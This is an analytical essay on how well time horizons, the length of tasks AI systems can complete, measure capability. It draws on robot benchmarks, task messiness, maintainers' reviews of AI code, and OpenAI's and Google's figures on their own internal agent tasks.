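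The BEHAVIOR results offer weak evidence that longer tasks are harder. The 2026 challenge kept the 50 tasks from 2025, whose demonstrations average 397 seconds, so the 50 new tasks must average about 306 seconds. The robot from He and colleagues succeeded on 38.1% of attempts at the older tasks and 43.8% at the new ones. Taken at face value, these figures give a slope of about 0.6, the same as in METR's software suite. But the gap is under six percentage points, and results vary so much between tasks that it could easily be due to chance.

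*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide this variation is. Its robot-control model, part of the ninth-placed entry, met an average of at least 75% of the goal conditions in 13 tasks and none in eight. One of the failures was attaching a camera to a tripod, where the model could not manage the precise final movement and the scoring gave no credit for a part that was almost attached.

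The number of steps has a clearer effect. *LADDER* (2026) tests robots on tasks that require one to ten object placements. The longer tasks mostly extend shorter ones in the same scene, with objects of the same size, so each object is no harder to grasp. Models trained for robot control succeeded on 85.4% of tasks with one placement, 26.9% with two and none with five.

If each placement had an independent 85.4% chance of success, the robot would complete two placements 73% of the time and five placements 45% of the time. The actual drop was far steeper, partly because the training demonstrations mostly covered single placements. When another AI model divided up the instructions and checked each result, success rose to 58.4% with two placements and 8.3% with five. Even perfect information about what to do next and when each placement was complete raised the five-placement figure to only 11.1%,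 so physical execution remained the main obstacle.

More time would probably not have helped much. Half of the failed attempts made no further progress after the first 28% of the time allowed.

Bagherieh and colleagues' trials on a real robot show that the effect of extra steps depends on the system. Three of their tasks have a single step and nine have several:

| System | Success on single-step tasks (27 trials) | Success on multi-step tasks (81 trials) |
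|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30% | 27% |
| FLUX 3 Action | 78% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with AMP1 | 93% | 98% |

Only FLUX did much worse on the tasks with several steps. Opus lined up four cubes with a spatula in all nine attempts, with an average of 126 seconds of movement per attempt. It failed two of nine attempts at pouring cubes onto a plate, a single-step task with 39 seconds of movement, because some cubes landed outside the plate. Opus failed only four times in total, which is too few to show that extra steps make no difference.

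Across these tests, a task's duration alone does not reliably predict success. Adding steps sharply lowers many robot-control models' success rates, but the kind of physical contact a task requires can matter more than the number of steps.

### Length within one family of tasks

A defender of human time can reply that it might still work as a scale within one family of physical tasks, such as putting objects into containers, even if it can't compare very different tasks. Each additional object takes a person a few more seconds and gives the robot another chance to drop something, so human time and difficulty for the robot increase together.

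The results from LADDER support this reply, although the benchmark counts placements instead of timing people. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), which tests AI assistants in a simulated environment, found a similar pattern across 120 tasks. Within each of its six task families, the eight models succeeded less often on tasks whose reference solutions required more actions. But the longer tasks may also have involved more searching or stricter safety rules, so length was not necessarily the cause.

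Even if task length predicts a robot's success within each family of tasks, tasks of the same length can have different success rates in different families. Suppose a person takes five seconds to put a cup on a shelf and five to push a plug into a socket. If a robot fails at 2% of the cups and 30% of the plugs, it will place four cups in a row 92% of the time and insert four plugs in a row 24% of the time, though each job takes a person 20 seconds. The robot would need separate horizons for cups and plugs, and neither horizon would predict its performance on the other task.

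The reply also fails when the extra time is only waiting, as when a stew simmers for three hours instead of one. METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and in physical work the range could be that wide among the tasks in one kitchen.

### Other ways to measure robots

#### Contact-rich steps

Many robot failures are more directly related to the number of steps that involve difficult contact, such as grasping, inserting and releasing, than to how long the task takes a person. In *VioLA* (2026), a humanoid robot failed every attempt to carry a bottle, with problems that included timing the grasp, switching from grasping to walking, and setting the bottle down upright. Larchenko and colleagues found that one failed grasp ended many of their robot's attempts, and that the human demonstrations contained almost no examples of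 recovery.

The number of skills in a task can also be used to predict how often a robot will complete it. *Openpi Comet* (2025), the account of the runner-up in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, describes tasks that typically combine 5 to 10 distinct skills. If a task needs seven skills and a robot performs each correctly 90% of the time, it will complete the whole task 48% of the time, which matches the 2026 winner's overall rate.

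Such counts depend on how researchers divide a task into steps. Larchenko and colleagues first split each of the 100 household tasks into stages of equal duration, for a total of 1,093, then divided the tasks by the skills involved, which gave 413. Steps also differ in difficulty. *RoboArena* (2025), which compares robot-control models in many real settings, found that the models picked up, placed and pushed objects more reliably than they used tools or handled cloth.

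*Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) describes another measure, the number of consecutive sub-tasks a robot completes before its first error. This gives credit for partial progress but not for recovering from a mistake, an ability that household work requires.

#### Variety of settings

A robot that can load one dishwasher may fail with a different rack or a differently worded request. Bagherieh and colleagues tested the effect of wording in 120 simulated tasks. With vaguer instructions, FLUX's success rate fell from 42.9% to 28.4%, while the rate for AMP1, which runs Google's Gemini 4 Argon, fell from 85.6% to 84.0%. The tasks required the same movements under both wordings, so human time would barely reflect this difference between the systems.

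Variety has no natural unit, however. Ten kitchens with the same type of cupboard may be an easier test than two with different types. Success rates across unfamiliar rooms, objects and instructions are useful alongside another measure but do not form a scale on their own.

#### Interventions per hour

For work without a clear end, such as driving, sweeping or sorting parcels, the number of interventions per hour helps show how many robots one person can supervise. If a robot needs help three times an hour and each intervention takes two minutes, one person could in principle look after ten robots. The figure is less useful for a single job with a definite result, such as assembling a cabinet. It also depends on how cautious the supervisor is, and a dropped sock and a near-collision count equally unless someone records the severity.

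#### Speed relative to a person

METR suggests that speed may be more informative than a time horizon when longer tasks are not harder for AI. He et al. compared their robot on 60 household tasks with human demonstrators who worked by remote control. The robot's successful attempts took an average of 211 seconds, while the demonstrators took 313. The robot would not necessarily be faster than people using their hands.

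Such figures can leave out thinking time. In both the BEHAVIOR Challenge and LADDER, the simulation pauses while an AI model computes its next action, whereas in a real kitchen the food would keep cooking. Larchenko and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to control the robot on 14 difficult tasks, where it met 64% of the goal conditions on average, compared with 11% for their own model. Astra's attempts typically ran about 17 times slower than real time.

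Speed also has to be reported with the success rate. FLUX's successful trials on Bagherieh and colleagues' tabletop tasks took an average of 44 seconds, less than a sixth of the time Opus took. But FLUX never succeeded at four of the 12 tasks, including covering three cubes with cups and then uncovering the yellow one.

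## How messy tasks change the measurement

Office workers, like household robots, have to deal with changing conditions and mistakes they can't undo. METR's software tasks leave out most of these difficulties. The tasks don't involve other people, mistakes rarely do lasting damage, and a program checks whether the result is right. Witkin calls many of the tasks "extremely unrealistic" and argues that METR's results are almost no help in judging whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

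### The 16 messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much these differences matter. Two contractors and a researcher checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 features that make real work messier than a test. A task gets one point for each feature, so its messiness score can range from 0 to 16. The features fall into roughly six kinds:

| Kind of messiness | Features | Example |
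|---|---|---|
| Unclear goals | Scoring rules not fully stated; unstated requirements; no fully automatic scoring | A small language model meets its accuracy target but is too slow to use |
| Weak feedback | No way to check the answer midway; effects with uncertain causes; information the worker has to find | A computer network sometimes slows down by itself, so it is hard to tell whether the latest change was to blame |
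| Scarce resources and lasting mistakes | A resource that runs out; no easy way back to the start; mistakes that permanently lower the score | A checker accepts only a few guesses |
| Other parties and changing conditions | An environment that changes by itself; coordination in real time; opponents who exploit weaknesses | A program has to withstand an adversary that attacks its weak points |
| Unfamiliar work | An unusual constraint; a need to modify one's own tools; a need to improve one's general ability | A programmer has to build a text-prediction model without using division |
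| Realistic origin | A real problem that nobody has simplified | A complete repair, not just one step of it |

METR's tasks scored 3.2 for messiness on average, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The score weights every feature equally, although a mistake that ruins the project probably matters more than an unusual constraint.

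### The effect at a fixed task length

Messier tasks tend to take people longer, so comparing success rates directly would confuse the effect of messiness with that of length. Kwa and colleagues used each task's length to predict how often AI systems should succeed at it, then compared the prediction with the actual rate. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8.1 percentage points. Messiness explained a quarter of the variation in success that length did not (R² = 0.25).

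Suppose two tasks each take a programmer two hours. In the first, the programmer gets a slow program from a real project, with a script that checks its output and running time, and has to make it finish within ten seconds. This task scores one point, for its realistic origin. In the second, an online shop is slow on some evenings and the owner wants it fixed. It scores six points:

- It is a real problem.
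- The number of visitors keeps changing.
- If the site gets faster, the cause may be the repair or a quiet evening.
- The programmer has to find out which pages customers complain about.
- No script can confirm that the repair worked.
- The owner judges the result.

An AI system that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks of average messiness would, by Kwa and colleagues' estimate, succeed on about 68% of two-hour tasks with a messiness score of 1 and 27% of those with a score of 6. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the same system would have a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 45 minutes on a suite of tasks that score 1 and about 40 minutes on a suite of tasks that score 6.

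These figures may exaggerate the effect. Kwa and colleagues chose the features partly because they seemed to cause trouble for the AI systems of the time. They warn that the estimate may therefore fit much older or newer systems less well.

Messiness can also hurt people more than AI. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues modified a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents. They replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names, and removed the mention of which report contained the answer. Baseliners then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", the name used in the question. The report was actually called "ARA report", so o1 found nothing and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely.

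Progress was no slower on messier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the less messy parts of the suite. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. These results partly answer Witkin, but even the messiest tasks were only moderately messy compared with writing a research paper.

### Automatic tests and human judges

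An automatic test checks a result for properties that someone specified in advance. In holistic scoring, a person who would have to use the result decides whether it is good enough. Suppose an AI system writes code that converts dates correctly but copies the same 50 lines into six files and explains none of them. The code passes a test of its output, but the maintainer may reject it because whoever changes those lines later will have to edit all six copies.

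Holistic scoring takes more time and effort to repeat than automatic tests, and the result depends on the judge. When Kwa and colleagues had people score AI solutions to issues in METR's own code, different maintainers' scores correlated at 88% to 91%, while contractors' scores correlated at only 50% to 60%. Maintainers were also faster, taking 3.5 minutes per solution compared with 8 for contractors.

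One of those issues shows how far AI performance can fall below what a task's length suggests. It required simple comments in ten files, which a maintainer wrote in less than five minutes. AI systems failed all 30 attempts.

### Code that passes its tests but is not fit to use

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic and holistic scoring on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the maintainers' tests, and METR then ran those tests on its code. METR's researchers also reviewed its attempts at 15 of the issues to see whether the projects could merge the code into their official versions without substantial extra work.

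The model passed the tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. None of the 15 attempts that METR reviewed was fit to merge. Each had at least three of these five problems:

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
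| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The issues were about as hard for the model as their length would suggest. Its horizon on METR's suite was about an hour, so with a slope of 0.6 it should succeed on about 44% of tasks lasting 1.3 hours, which is close to the 38% that passed the tests. The large difference appeared only when people judged the code.

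No successes in 15 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 18%. If every issue had the average length and the slope were 0.6, the model's horizon would be about 44 minutes when scored by tests and at most 14 minutes when scored by reviewers. Holistic scoring would then shorten the horizon by at least a factor of three.

Code that is not ready to merge can still save work. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair an attempt, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The 26-minute figure, which comes from only four attempts, is about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the work themselves. Both estimates are rough, and METR made them, not the maintainers. The issues came from METR's experiment in which AI tools slowed developers down, and METR thinks the repair work may help explain that result.

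The two projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, so the same code might be acceptable in a small private project. METR also used a basic agent, and better instructions might have led the model to write the missing tests and documentation.

#### The maintainers' review of 2026

In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to their projects. The three projects, which The Decoder names as scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, are part of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs. The Decoder reports that the maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, puts the share at between half and two-thirds, depending on the AI model. The maintainers' reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to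 fix the original problem.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had already merged. They did not know which changes were human-written, and they accepted only 68% of those that were. METR therefore reports AI results as a percentage of this human rate. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the model scores 50%. This adjustment keeps METR from attributing to AI the rejections that reflect the reviewers' strictness or inconsistency.

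The two studies are not comparable, so the difference between none of 15 attempts and about half of the changes that passed their tests is not good evidence of rapid progress. The 2025 study included attempts that had failed the tests, and only four of its 15 had passed. The models, projects and reviewers also differed.

### Tests of judgment

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks in which even a rough check requires judgment, whereas software maintainers can at least run a program to see whether it works. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review.

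The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It doesn't define the bar. Perhaps a design can meet METR's minimum standard even if its researchers wouldn't want to use it.

Newsroom America gives no human result for this task, which makes a score of zero hard to interpret. In the study of software projects, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes written by humans. If METR's researchers rejected most evaluations designed by their colleagues, the models' failure would be less striking.

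In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America does not report by how much. The task probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) had used two months earlier to evaluate Opus 5.5 before its release. Doing worse at this would matter for research, because a scientist who can't tell a good argument from a bad one may spend months on the wrong project.

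The September evaluation also tested costly work through one of its five tasks, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the NanoGPT contest. When experiments are expensive, a system can't try every idea and keep the ones that work. In METR's July study of the contest, even the best agent achieved less with $10,000 than human labour would have. Opus 5.5 has since beaten human experts at planning experiments, but only experiments with quick, reliable scores.

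Ratings such as "borderline above the bar" don't convert into minutes, so researchers can't use them to extend METR's trend line to this kind of work. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for tasks that are hard to check.

### A fixed factor or a growing gap

These results could mean that messiness shortens every system's horizon by roughly the same factor. Horizons on messy work would then double as quickly as on METR's suite, but reach any given length later. The best evidence for this is that systems improved equally on the messier and less messy tasks up to May 2025.

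Changing the horizon by a fixed factor has a limited effect on forecasts. Kwa and colleagues started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which would give a one-month horizon after 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would delay that by 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by another 4.8 years.

If each point of messiness always had the effect it has near a 50% success rate, the horizon for writing research papers would be about 9 to 90 times shorter than on METR's average task. With a four-month doubling time, it would lag by one to two years. But this calculation extrapolates far beyond the messiest task in the suite, and it is least certain for the kind of work that matters most to the forecast.

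On the other reading, the gap grows because of how AI companies train their systems. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer, which is often possible in mathematics and programming, but not when someone is choosing a research topic or explaining a design to colleagues. If the horizon on checkable work is five times as long as the horizon on messy work today, and the two double every four and eight months respectively, it will be 40 times as long in two years.

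The equal gains up to May 2025 are weak evidence against a growing gap, because most of the messier tasks in that comparison were also scored automatically, so training on checkable work could have improved results on all the tasks. The models' very long horizons on easily verified software tasks and their poor results in METR's judgment tests both fit a growing gap. But a gap measured at one time could also come from a fixed factor.

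Only a comparison across several dates can show whether the gap is growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's internal records that horizons on its employees' real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. The only comparison over time for the judgment tests suggests improvement, since the models' evaluation designs rose from "clearly below the bar" within a year.

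METR's 2025 study of software projects gives a reason the gap might stop growing. If language models can judge documentation or design well enough, companies can use those judgments to train models on work that no program can check. METR also saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet make some progress towards goals of this kind, even when it didn't fully meet them.

The share of test-passing code that maintainers accept is a more direct way to compare the two readings. If maintainers always rejected half of it, no system could succeed on more than 50% of issues by their standards, even if it passed every test. A system's 50% horizon on the tests could then keep growing while its 50% horizon by the maintainers' standards stayed close to zero. The gap between the two horizons could remain a fixed factor only if maintainers accepted a larger share as systems improved.

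According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the maintainers' acceptance rate in METR's 2026 study may have risen more slowly than test scores, though this finding is weaker than the main result. The acceptance rate can rise by fewer percentage points than test scores even when maintainers accept a growing share of the solutions that pass the tests. For example, if test scores rose from 40% to 60% and the accepted share of passing solutions rose from 50% to 60%, the overall acceptance rate would rise from 20% to 36%, a smaller gain than that of test scores in percentage points but a larger one in proportion. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the study provides no evidence about systems released since.

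## Horizons measured on real work inside AI companies

In September and November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for AI agents on tasks that its researchers had given them. Some of these requests were ambiguous or impossible, unlike METR's test tasks. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, so readers can estimate a time horizon from the results and compare it with horizons based on benchmarks.

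### How OpenAI scored its researchers' requests

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) gives coding agents' success rates from January to July on requests that staff made during their work. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and the people who build its research infrastructure.

OpenAI used estimates of human time instead of timing people. It scored the requests with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records of work into categories. The report mentions no human estimators, so an AI system probably estimated the times too. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a separate study of OpenAI's coding tool Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, also used an automated pipeline. It expressed the length of a request as the hours an experienced person would need.

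OpenAI included only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and left out any point on its graph based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. In the September figures, a task counted as a success even if a human helped the agent. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. For example, if agents complete 20 out of 100 such tasks and need help with 11 of those 20, their success rate is 20% with help and 9% without.

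OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives the success rate without help. Between March and October, it rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI had also updated its method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the figures from the two reports do not form a single series.

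In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is consistent with a success rate of 35% on tasks of less than a day, because an agent can complete some tasks that take days, especially with help, and still fail most of the shorter ones on its own.

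### Success by kind of work

The November report also breaks down success without help by the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models and delivers their answers | 25% |

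EconoTimes dates the highest and lowest figures to the period from 1 August to 18 October. The figures for technical questions and training environments come from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

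Some of these differences may reflect task length. If requests to monitor training are usually shorter than requests to write serving code, agents would do better at monitoring even if the two were equally hard. But the differences are large enough that a single horizon for "AI research" could mislead someone deciding which jobs to hand over to agents.

### A two-hour horizon and a 16-minute horizon

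One can draw METR's success curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month. This assumes that all two-to-four-hour tasks take 2 hours 50 minutes and all four-to-eight-hour tasks take 5 hours 40 minutes, which are the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. The results are:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

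The 80% horizons are much less certain than the 50% horizons because they lie far below the shortest tasks used in the calculation. Rounding in OpenAI's percentages alone could put the October figure anywhere from about 12 to 21 minutes.

The curve became flatter between March and October, so the 50% horizon went from four times to eight times the length of the 80% horizon. Combining different kinds of work can flatten a curve. Suppose half of all requests are for monitoring and half are for serving code, and that task length doesn't affect the success rate for either. The average success rate would be 52% at every length. The agents would have no 80% horizon, even though they succeeded at almost 80% of the monitoring tasks.

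Researchers can still find an agent useful when its 80% horizon is short. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer together with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at the busiest time of a typical day. Someone working this way can drop or correct a failed attempt, so they do not need every agent to succeed alone 80% of the time.

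### Google's chart and Naam's comparison

Google DeepMind published a chart with the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam describes it as very close to OpenAI's, with success rates for tasks of different lengths from the company's own work. He estimates from the chart that the 80% horizon is about nine minutes. Because the chart covers only one period, it can't show whether that horizon is growing. The comparison with OpenAI depends on whether the two companies estimated human time and judged success in the same way.

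*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, describes AI research at the company similarly. Its main findings are that the research process as a whole has not sped up significantly, and that some parts are becoming automated while people remain involved.

In September, Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, had set out a sceptic's case on whether AI will rapidly improve itself. His November comparison of real work with benchmarks has three steps:

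1. He finds the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. This is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment to OpenAI's figure.
2. He estimates the 80% horizon that the same models would have on METR's tasks. For this he uses Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities (ECI). Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five ECI points.
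3. He divides the benchmark-based horizon by the one from real work. The result is 41 for Google and 33 for OpenAI.

These ratios imply benchmark-based horizons of about 6 hours 10 minutes for Google's agents and 8 hours 50 minutes for OpenAI's. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's chart as four hours, so the OpenAI estimate is a little over one doubling beyond a model that METR has tested. The five-point rule therefore has a limited effect on the result. If Naam had started from Mythos Preview and assumed seven points per doubling, the ratio for OpenAI would have been about 26 rather than 33.

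Naam also compares real work with *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which AI progress speeds up dramatically. He finds that its original scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could do by a factor of more than 100. The ratios of 33 and 41, by contrast, compare real work with horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements.

#### The adjustment for impossible requests

Naam raised OpenAI's 80% horizon to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. Such problems can limit success at every task length. If one request in ten is impossible, a perfect agent scores 90%, and an observed success rate of 46% means the agent completed 51% of the possible tasks.

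Applying this correction to the October curve gives:

| Share of requests that no agent could complete | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Benchmark-based horizon ÷ 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 32 |
| 10% | 3 hours | 26 minutes | 20 |
| 20% | 4 hours 8 minutes | 44 minutes | 12 |

This table shows how much such an adjustment can matter, but it does not reproduce Naam's calculation, which raised a lower figure to 16 minutes. He reports that the uncertainty in his adjustment hardly changes his overall conclusions. In the table, too, a large gap remains even if a fifth of the requests were impossible.

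Google's figure of 9 minutes does not include this adjustment, so the difference between 9 and 16 minutes is not evidence that OpenAI's agents are better. Removing impossible requests makes sense for measuring what an agent can do with a clear and possible task, but an employer who wants to know how often a request will produce a usable result needs the unadjusted figure, unless staff can learn to write clearer requests.

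### Corrections that would shrink the gap

The people in the two comparisons may differ in how well they know the project. METR times newcomers, and in a small experiment on METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, a 16-minute task would take a newcomer between 1 hour 20 minutes and 4 hours 50 minutes. The gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to a factor of between 2 and 7.

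Naam accepts that context explains part of the gap, but estimates its effect at up to a factor of ten, which would leave a gap of a factor of three or four. The effect could be larger for tasks this short, since the time a newcomer spends learning the project matters most on short tasks. However, no correction is needed if the classifier estimated how long the work would take a skilled person new to the project.

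The language models' estimates for WeirdML differed widely, which suggests that errors in the estimates could also be larger than the effect of context. The real gap is smaller than Naam's if OpenAI's classifier consistently underestimates how long research tasks take, and larger if it consistently overestimates them.

Counting every intervention as a failure also lowers OpenAI's success rate. A researcher might interrupt an agent after changing their mind about what they want, or correct a mistake the agent would have found by itself. METR's agents work from fixed instructions without interruption.

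The comparison may also be between the work of several models and the horizon of the best one. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI named shifts to more expensive models as one possible reason for the growth in spending on agents, which suggests that researchers were not all using the same model. If weaker models did some of the work, the average success rate understates what the strongest model could do.

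### Corrections that would widen the gap

Researchers choose what to delegate and have little reason to give an agent a task they expect it to fail, so agents would probably succeed less often on a random sample of the researchers' work. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. If planning is harder for agents than the tasks they usually receive, including more of it would lower their success rate and widen the gap.

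Some recorded successes may also be failures that nobody has noticed. OpenAI's staff complained of low-quality output, and TechRadar reports that tasks that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. If the classifier scores a task before anyone finds such a mistake, the measured success rate is too high.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias the result in either direction. A researcher may say nothing because the output was fine, or abandon a session because it was useless. The classifier can't distinguish these cases without other evidence of what happened.

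The companies' incentives are also mixed. OpenAI and Google benefit if customers and investors think their agents are capable, but also if governments think people remain in control of AI research. OpenAI chose the classifier, the categories and the rules for excluding data. An outside reviewer could compare a sample of the classifier's results with the judgments of the researchers who made the requests.

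Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The estimate cannot provide a third horizon because it measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how often it succeeds at tasks of a given length. METR has assessed the pace of research at Anthropic from outside, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

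### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, and the March and October curves support this at an 80% success rate. The 80% horizons for the two months differ by only about 30%, which would mean one doubling every 19 months, and rounding could account for the whole difference.

At a 50% success rate, the gap between the horizons on OpenAI's and METR's tasks grows much more slowly. The horizon on OpenAI's tasks rose by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling every five months, compared with roughly every four months on METR's tasks. Agents became much better at long tasks, but the estimated 80% horizon did not rise to match, so whether progress on real work looks fast or slow depends largely on the success rate chosen.

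Changes in the mix of tasks could explain some of the growth at 50%. OpenAI warned in November that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of requests and the rest were writing serving code, the success rates in OpenAI's breakdown imply that overall success would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring and technical help, which agents do well at, were among the kinds of work that grew most between January and August. But OpenAI measured that growth by the amount of text agents produced, for tasks of all lengths, so it does not show how the mix changed within the two-to-four-hour group.

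Researchers may also give agents harder work as their confidence grows, which would hide some of the agents' progress. Johnston and colleagues found a similar shift outside OpenAI, where the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task of more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI groups tasks by length, which accounts for a move to longer tasks but not to harder tasks of the same length.

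OpenAI could save a sample of requests from March, with the files as they were at the time, and give them to each new model. This would separate improvements in the agents from changes in the mix of requests. People who had not seen the agents' work could estimate how long each task would take a person, and the researchers who made the requests could judge the results.

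## Whether horizons can rank AI systems on one scale

The choice of success rate affected how fast OpenAI's agents seemed to improve, and it can also decide which of two systems looks better. Any list of time horizons puts systems in some order. To call one system simply more capable than another, though, that order has to stay the same when someone changes:

- the required success rate
- the domain
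- the mix of tasks within a domain

Ranking AI systems requires less accuracy from the scale than measuring them does, because an error shared by all the task lengths would not change the systems' order.

### Changing the success rate

Suppose system A has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6, and system B has a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 1.2. Raising the success rate to 80% requires halving task length 2.31 times for A but only 1.16 times for B. Their 80% horizons are therefore about 24 and 40 minutes, so A ranks higher at 50% success and B ranks higher at 80%.

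The two success curves cross at 67.5 minutes, where both systems succeed 62% of the time. B does better on shorter tasks and A on longer ones. Two curves of METR's shape with different slopes always cross somewhere, so the systems' ranking by horizon reverses at some success rate. The reversal matters only if someone might require that rate. On METR's figures, the first GPT-4 would overtake Claude Opus 4.5 only at a success rate too close to 100% for anyone to measure.

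Recent systems are much closer together. METR's published horizons for four models from 2026 include a reversal:

| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Likely at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 hours 42 minutes | 54 minutes |

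At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.6 has twice the horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but at 80% its horizon is shorter. Their curves cross at a success rate of about 74%, on tasks that take people a little over two hours. Mythos Preview has the longest horizon at both 50% and 80%.

The reversal may come from the fitting method. When METR adjusted for failures on easy tasks, Opus 4.6 had a longer 80% horizon than Gemini. METR did not publish the same adjustment for Gemini, whose horizon might also have lengthened.

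If every system has the same slope, the curves never cross and the systems rank in the same order at every success rate. Because a model with a shared slope predicted left-out tasks best, METR concluded that estimating a separate slope for each system adds too much noise to be worthwhile. This is a good reason to distrust small reversals in rank, but it does not show that the slopes are equal. Slopes estimated from about 230 tasks can be so noisy that a shared slope predicts better even when the true slopes differ.

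On 30-minute tasks, the published curves predict a success rate of 87% for Opus 4.6 and 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Confirming that gap could take several hundred tasks of about that length, which is more than METR's whole suite contains.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Correcting every system's horizon by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged.

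### Changing the domain

Suppose system X has a horizon of 16 hours in software and 4 minutes in computer use, while Y has 4 hours in software and 1 hour in computer use. X leads in software and Y leads in computer use, so an overall ranking has to combine the two domains.

A geometric mean is a natural way to combine horizons that differ by such large factors. With equal weights, X scores about 62 minutes and Y scores 120. With 80% of the weight on software, X scores about 321 minutes and Y scores 182. X overtakes Y when software has about 66% of the weight.

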